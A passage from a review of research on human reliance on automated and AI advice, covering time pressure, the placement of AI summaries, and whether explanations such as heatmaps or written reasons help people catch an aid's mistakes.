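When advice only slows the opposing answer, the person still needs evidence from the aircraft to respond. They can respond before learning much from the screen if the advice adds enough evidence of its own.

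In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues first used this model with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Each of their 24 participants made 2,400 decisions, half of them with the aid.

| Advice | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy on matched trials without it | Time for correct answers with the aid | Time without it |
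|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slowed them down. The model predicts this pattern if advice mainly holds back the opposing answer. Overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, slightly higher than for either the people or the aid alone. The payment scheme may have made people more cautious about accepting advice, since accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice.

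In the 2023 study, Loft and colleagues compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. People mostly used the less reliable aid as an adviser, but advice from the more reliable one added evidence directly. People who let advice count more directly as evidence also trusted the aid more. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, people generally start using advice this way when the aid is more reliable than they are.

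Van Maanen's account left open whether people who distrust an aid would still copy it when its answer comes first. These experiments suggest that they copy it less. Both aids' advice was on the screen from the start and equally easy to bring to mind, so availability alone can't explain why people used the two aids differently.

### Time pressure

Van Maanen predicted that people in a hurry would copy an aid more if its answer came first. In the pathology experiment, the mean weight of advice rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, a significant difference.

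The experts may have had good reason to rely more on the aid when they had only ten seconds, because their own estimates were worse. If the aid's typical error was the same as theirs without a time limit, and the errors were unrelated, the best weight of advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 when time was short, almost exactly the increase Rosbach and colleagues observed. Hurried estimates also vary more from one occasion to the next, which can raise the measured weight of advice even if people pay no more attention to the aid.

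Experts abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times each. Their average error in these cases was larger with the limit (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), which the researchers interpret as a more severe bias. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other evidence is mixed. In their first experiment, Branch and colleagues let radiologists view scans for between a fifth of a second and a minute, and found no sign that viewing time affected the radiologists' final estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people with less time stayed closer to an aid's predictions of student performance, and another in which people under time pressure relied less on an aid.

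The disagreement may arise because using advice can take time. A pathologist can adopt a percentage at a glance, but an air-traffic controller who sees a conflict between the advice and the aircraft may need longer to decide. Strickland and colleagues warn that an imperfect aid could therefore be a drawback when people must respond quickly.

### Summaries placed before or after other material

Search engines and online shops now often show an AI-written summary above the source material. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms.

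People who saw a summary about benefits had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw one about harms had attitudes 0.27 less favourable. (A standard deviation measures how much attitudes vary between people.) Moving the summary from the middle to the top strengthened the effect by 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, though only the increase for harms was significant by itself. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

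Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of placement to anchoring. More people may also have read the summary when it was at the top, which would have given it more influence even if order didn't matter to those who read everything.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of order by showing information in stages. Their 278 participants first read the seller's description of a product, such as a camera or a dog leash. They then saw an AI summary before or after four customer reviews, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each stage. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

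The researchers' statistical model implies the following average movements towards the summary's opinion, in points on the scale.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Average of both | 0.89 | 0.39 |

A summary had less than half as much influence when it came last. Positive summaries may have had little effect in either position because the seller's description had already given people a good impression.

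Many attitude ratings didn't change. After a summary, 55% stayed the same if the reviews had the same message and 46% if they conflicted. After reviews, the figures were 43% and 23%. These percentages combine both orders, so the share unchanged after a summary shown last was probably higher. But late summaries still changed some people's minds, since ratings moved by 0.39 on average.

Simple anchoring doesn't explain the whole pattern. If people stayed close to whatever they saw first, reviews should also have lost influence when they came second, but they moved ratings about equally in either position. People who had just read reviews may have thought that a summary of such reviews added little, whereas reviews could still add detail to a summary. Wang and colleagues measured the change after each source but didn't compare the final opinions of people who saw the same information in different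 orders. That comparison would show more directly whether the first source had a lasting effect.

People underestimated the summaries' influence. The summary changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%.

### Moving away from advice

Seeing advice first can also push people away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who formed their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. In all five of their studies, those who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it. One study linked this effect to how confident people were in the advice.

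This seems to contradict anchoring, but the quality of the advice may reconcile the two. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who answered before seeing advice were less influenced by bad advice and didn't move away from good, middle-of-the-road advice. This made them more accurate, although people did better with advice in either order than without it.

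A habit of adjusting a little from the advice could produce both errors. Suppose the correct answer is 50 and people who see advice first move 10 points from it in whichever direction seems plausible. If the advice is 90, they answer 80, which is still too close to the advice. If the advice is 50, they answer 40 or 60 when they should have accepted it. Someone who had estimated 48 before seeing advice of 50 would probably take it as confirmation and stay near it.

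Averages can hide this second error. If half of the people given advice of 50 answer 40 and the other half answer 60, their average is 50, and they appear to have adopted the advice completely even though nobody did. The push-away effect also suggests that people who see an answer first don't simply copy it. They may start from the advice and still feel that they ought to change it.

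## Whether showing the aid's reasons changes whom people follow

In most of these experiments, the aid gave an answer without explaining it. If this is partly why people reject advice, as van Maanen argues, people who disagree with an aid should follow it more often when it shows its reasons. The understandability ratings in his number task fit this prediction but couldn't test it. The effect may also be small. Participants in the swapped-answer experiments favoured whichever number they believed was theirs, and seeing an aid's reasons wouldn't make people believe its answer was theirs.

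### When more reliance helps

When people follow an aid more often, their decisions improve only if this adds more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose people follow 70% of an aid's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice on yes-or-no questions. The table shows how accurate they would be with three aids, and how explanations could change their accuracy.

| Effect of explanations | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid right 40% of the time |
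|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 55% | 52% |
| People follow all advice 10 points more often | 67.5% | 55% | 50% |
| People follow only correct advice 10 points more often | 70% | 60% | 56% |

If explanations increase acceptance of all advice equally, accuracy rises only when the aid is right more than half the time. Telling people to follow the aid more often would have the same effect. Explanations make people better at recognising when the aid is right only if they increase acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

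### Remembering, checking and being convinced

A red mark on an X-ray may make an aid's diagnosis of a fracture easy to remember, but it also shows the doctor where to look. If she finds no crack there, she has grounds for rejecting the diagnosis. If the aid instead adds that the pattern is "highly consistent with a fracture", she has nothing new to check, but the expert tone may convince her.

Explanations that are merely memorable or convincing should make people accept more advice, whether correct or wrong, while explanations that people can check should make them accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. Experiments can therefore detect checking by measuring separately how often people accept correct and wrong advice. To tell whether an explanation worked because people remembered it or because it sounded convincing is harder, since researchers would need to vary its tone while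 keeping it equally easy to recall.

### Explanations of car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model's verdict appeared beside each car's photographs and specifications, and half the participants also saw a written explanation. The verdicts were right 75% of the time.

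Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not significant. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people recognise the aid's mistakes. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. If the aid had been right half the time, the same changes in acceptance would have raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

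Half of the participants also saw two other verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Seeing the two verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, and when they conflicted, people decided much as they would have without them.

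Agreement between the verdicts was unrelated to whether the aid was right, so it couldn't have helped anyone check the advice. People may have found the agreement convincing. The aid's answer may also have come to mind more easily because it appeared on the screen three times instead of once.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with an aid that was right only half the time. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could revise their answers after seeing the aid's. For 102 of them, the aid also showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to its answer. The original program was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce mistakes that people could identify.

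The explanations had little effect on people's choices. The published correlations imply that people who saw them switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 0.3 more times over the 12 cars, and from wrong to correct about 0.1 more times. Neither difference is statistically significant. People rarely switched, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless describe two opposing effects of how transparent people found the aid. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. But among people who held these beliefs equally strongly, those who found the aid more transparent accepted less wrong advice. On a scale similar to a correlation, the first effect was 0.43 and the second was −0.26, for a net effect of 0.17 toward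 accepting more wrong advice.

The researchers conclude that transparency increases reliance without making people better at correcting their mistakes. But the net effect on acceptance of correct advice was also 0.17, so people who found the aid more transparent followed it more whether it was right or wrong. This fits the idea that the aid's answers came to mind more easily or sounded more convincing.

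These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between people who did and didn't see explanations. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but participants rated the aid's transparency, competence and responsibility after judging all the cars. Someone who had often followed the aid might have rated it higher to justify doing so. Perceived transparency also appeared to protect people against wrong advice only after statistical adjustment for perceived competence and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the aid more transparent accepted slightly more wrong advice (a correlation of 0.14).

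### Heatmaps on mammograms

Explanations appeared to make radiologists less likely to accept wrong advice. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) studied six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience. Each read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They first worked alone, then with an aid's rating of how suspicious each scan was, and finally with the rating and a heatmap. The heatmap coloured the areas that had most influenced the aid.

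The researchers changed the aid's rating by one category on 30% of the scans without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often these altered ratings led the radiologists to a wrong decision.

| Radiologists and order | Rating alone | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| All six, rating shown before their own decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| All six, rating shown after their own decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |
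| Two least experienced, rating shown before their own decision | 41.7% | 20.0% |

With the heatmaps, these percentages fell by about half in both orders, as they would if radiologists used the heatmaps to check the ratings. If people follow advice more when its reasons are available, the percentages should have risen.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the least experienced radiologists, the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% was from 25 wrong decisions to 12, out of 60 made by only two people. The heatmaps came last, when everyone had read each scan twice and had seen the aid make mistakes, so the radiologists might have followed fewer wrong ratings in the third session even without them. Showing heatmaps to half of the radiologists in the second session would have helped separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the earlier sessions.

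The altered ratings may also have been unusually easy to check. If the researchers changed only the ratings, the heatmaps still reflected the program's original analysis. A radiologist might then have seen a highly suspicious rating beside a heatmap that showed nothing alarming. When a program makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis, so it may support the wrong answer.

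On scans with unaltered ratings, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% without the aid and 90.1% with ratings and heatmaps. They evidently didn't reject all advice, but the ratings alone might have produced this improvement, so it is unclear whether the heatmaps made them more likely to accept correct advice.

Even when an aid points to part of an image, people don't always check it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents changed their assessments after seeing an aid's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the aid was the main reason.

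### Fluent explanations

A language model can write a confident explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent text makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but it found no study that tested this directly.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may be persuaded by explanations they haven't read closely. The experiment presented the same kind of information about an aid's prediction as highlighting, a bar chart or text. Text and charts made people more likely to switch to the aid's answer than no explanation did, while highlighting had no significant effect. People with no experience of AI who received text switched to correct advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, which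 87% of participants failed to follow. But the aid agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

The format may not explain all of the difference in switching. Spillner and colleagues tested text and charts in a later round, when the aid used a different model, so the advice may also have differed.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 228 students answer questions on their own, then let them discuss each one with ChatGPT for up to three turns. Before giving a final answer, half of the students received a short prompt to reflect on its explanations. The prompted students accepted 39.7% of wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% among those who received no prompt.

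Both groups could ask for reasons and received about equally accurate recommendations, so the prompt seems to have changed how students used the advice. Ren reports that it did not make them reject ChatGPT's answers indiscriminately. But every student with access to ChatGPT could see fluent explanations, so measuring how much the explanations contributed to the 62.4% would have required a group that saw only the answers.

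### Looking at the explanation or the evidence

Reading an explanation can take attention away from the information people need to check it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked people's eye movements as they considered an aid's suggestions for a shift plan. When the aid explained its suggestions, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more suggestions or become significantly more confident.

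The researchers believe that people used the explanations for reassurance instead of evaluating them. But reassurance should have raised people's confidence, and confidence did not clearly rise. Even large changes in where people looked were only barely statistically significant, so the sample was probably small, and the study could have missed a modest effect on acceptance or confidence.

People may also use explanations and evidence for different purposes. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the aid more tended to follow its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) but use the evidence less (−0.29). People who used the aid's explanations more also tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may lead people to examine the evidence, but examining it may also reveal mistakes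 that make them trust the aid less.

Some explanations encourage people to compare possible answers, for example by showing similar past cases, evidence for and against a diagnosis, or how an image would have to differ for the aid's answer to change. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found more consistently positive results for these methods than for heatmaps and similar explanations. In one study it covers, giving 10 participants evidence on both sides improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the aid's reliability. In another, showing 16 participants similar cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. These samples are small, and the review's strongest evidence, from 118 people, includes ratings of trust and satisfaction, which don't show whether decisions improved.

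### Available reasons or a better check

Showing people an aid's reasons does not reliably make them follow it. Explanations slightly increased reliance on the aid in one car-price experiment and had no clear effect in the other, and radiologists accepted wrong advice less often when shown heatmaps. Better decisions seem to depend more on whether an explanation helps people check the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to advice brought no further improvement. They also cite work suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves.

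The evidence that reasons help people check an aid's advice is limited, because the most striking result comes from six radiologists who always saw the heatmaps last. Availability may also explain some of the increase in acceptance among the car buyers, although a convincing tone could have had the same effect. Van Maanen recommended showing an aid's reasoning to make people take its advice more seriously. To improve decisions, it makes more sense to show evidence that would look different if the advice were wrong.
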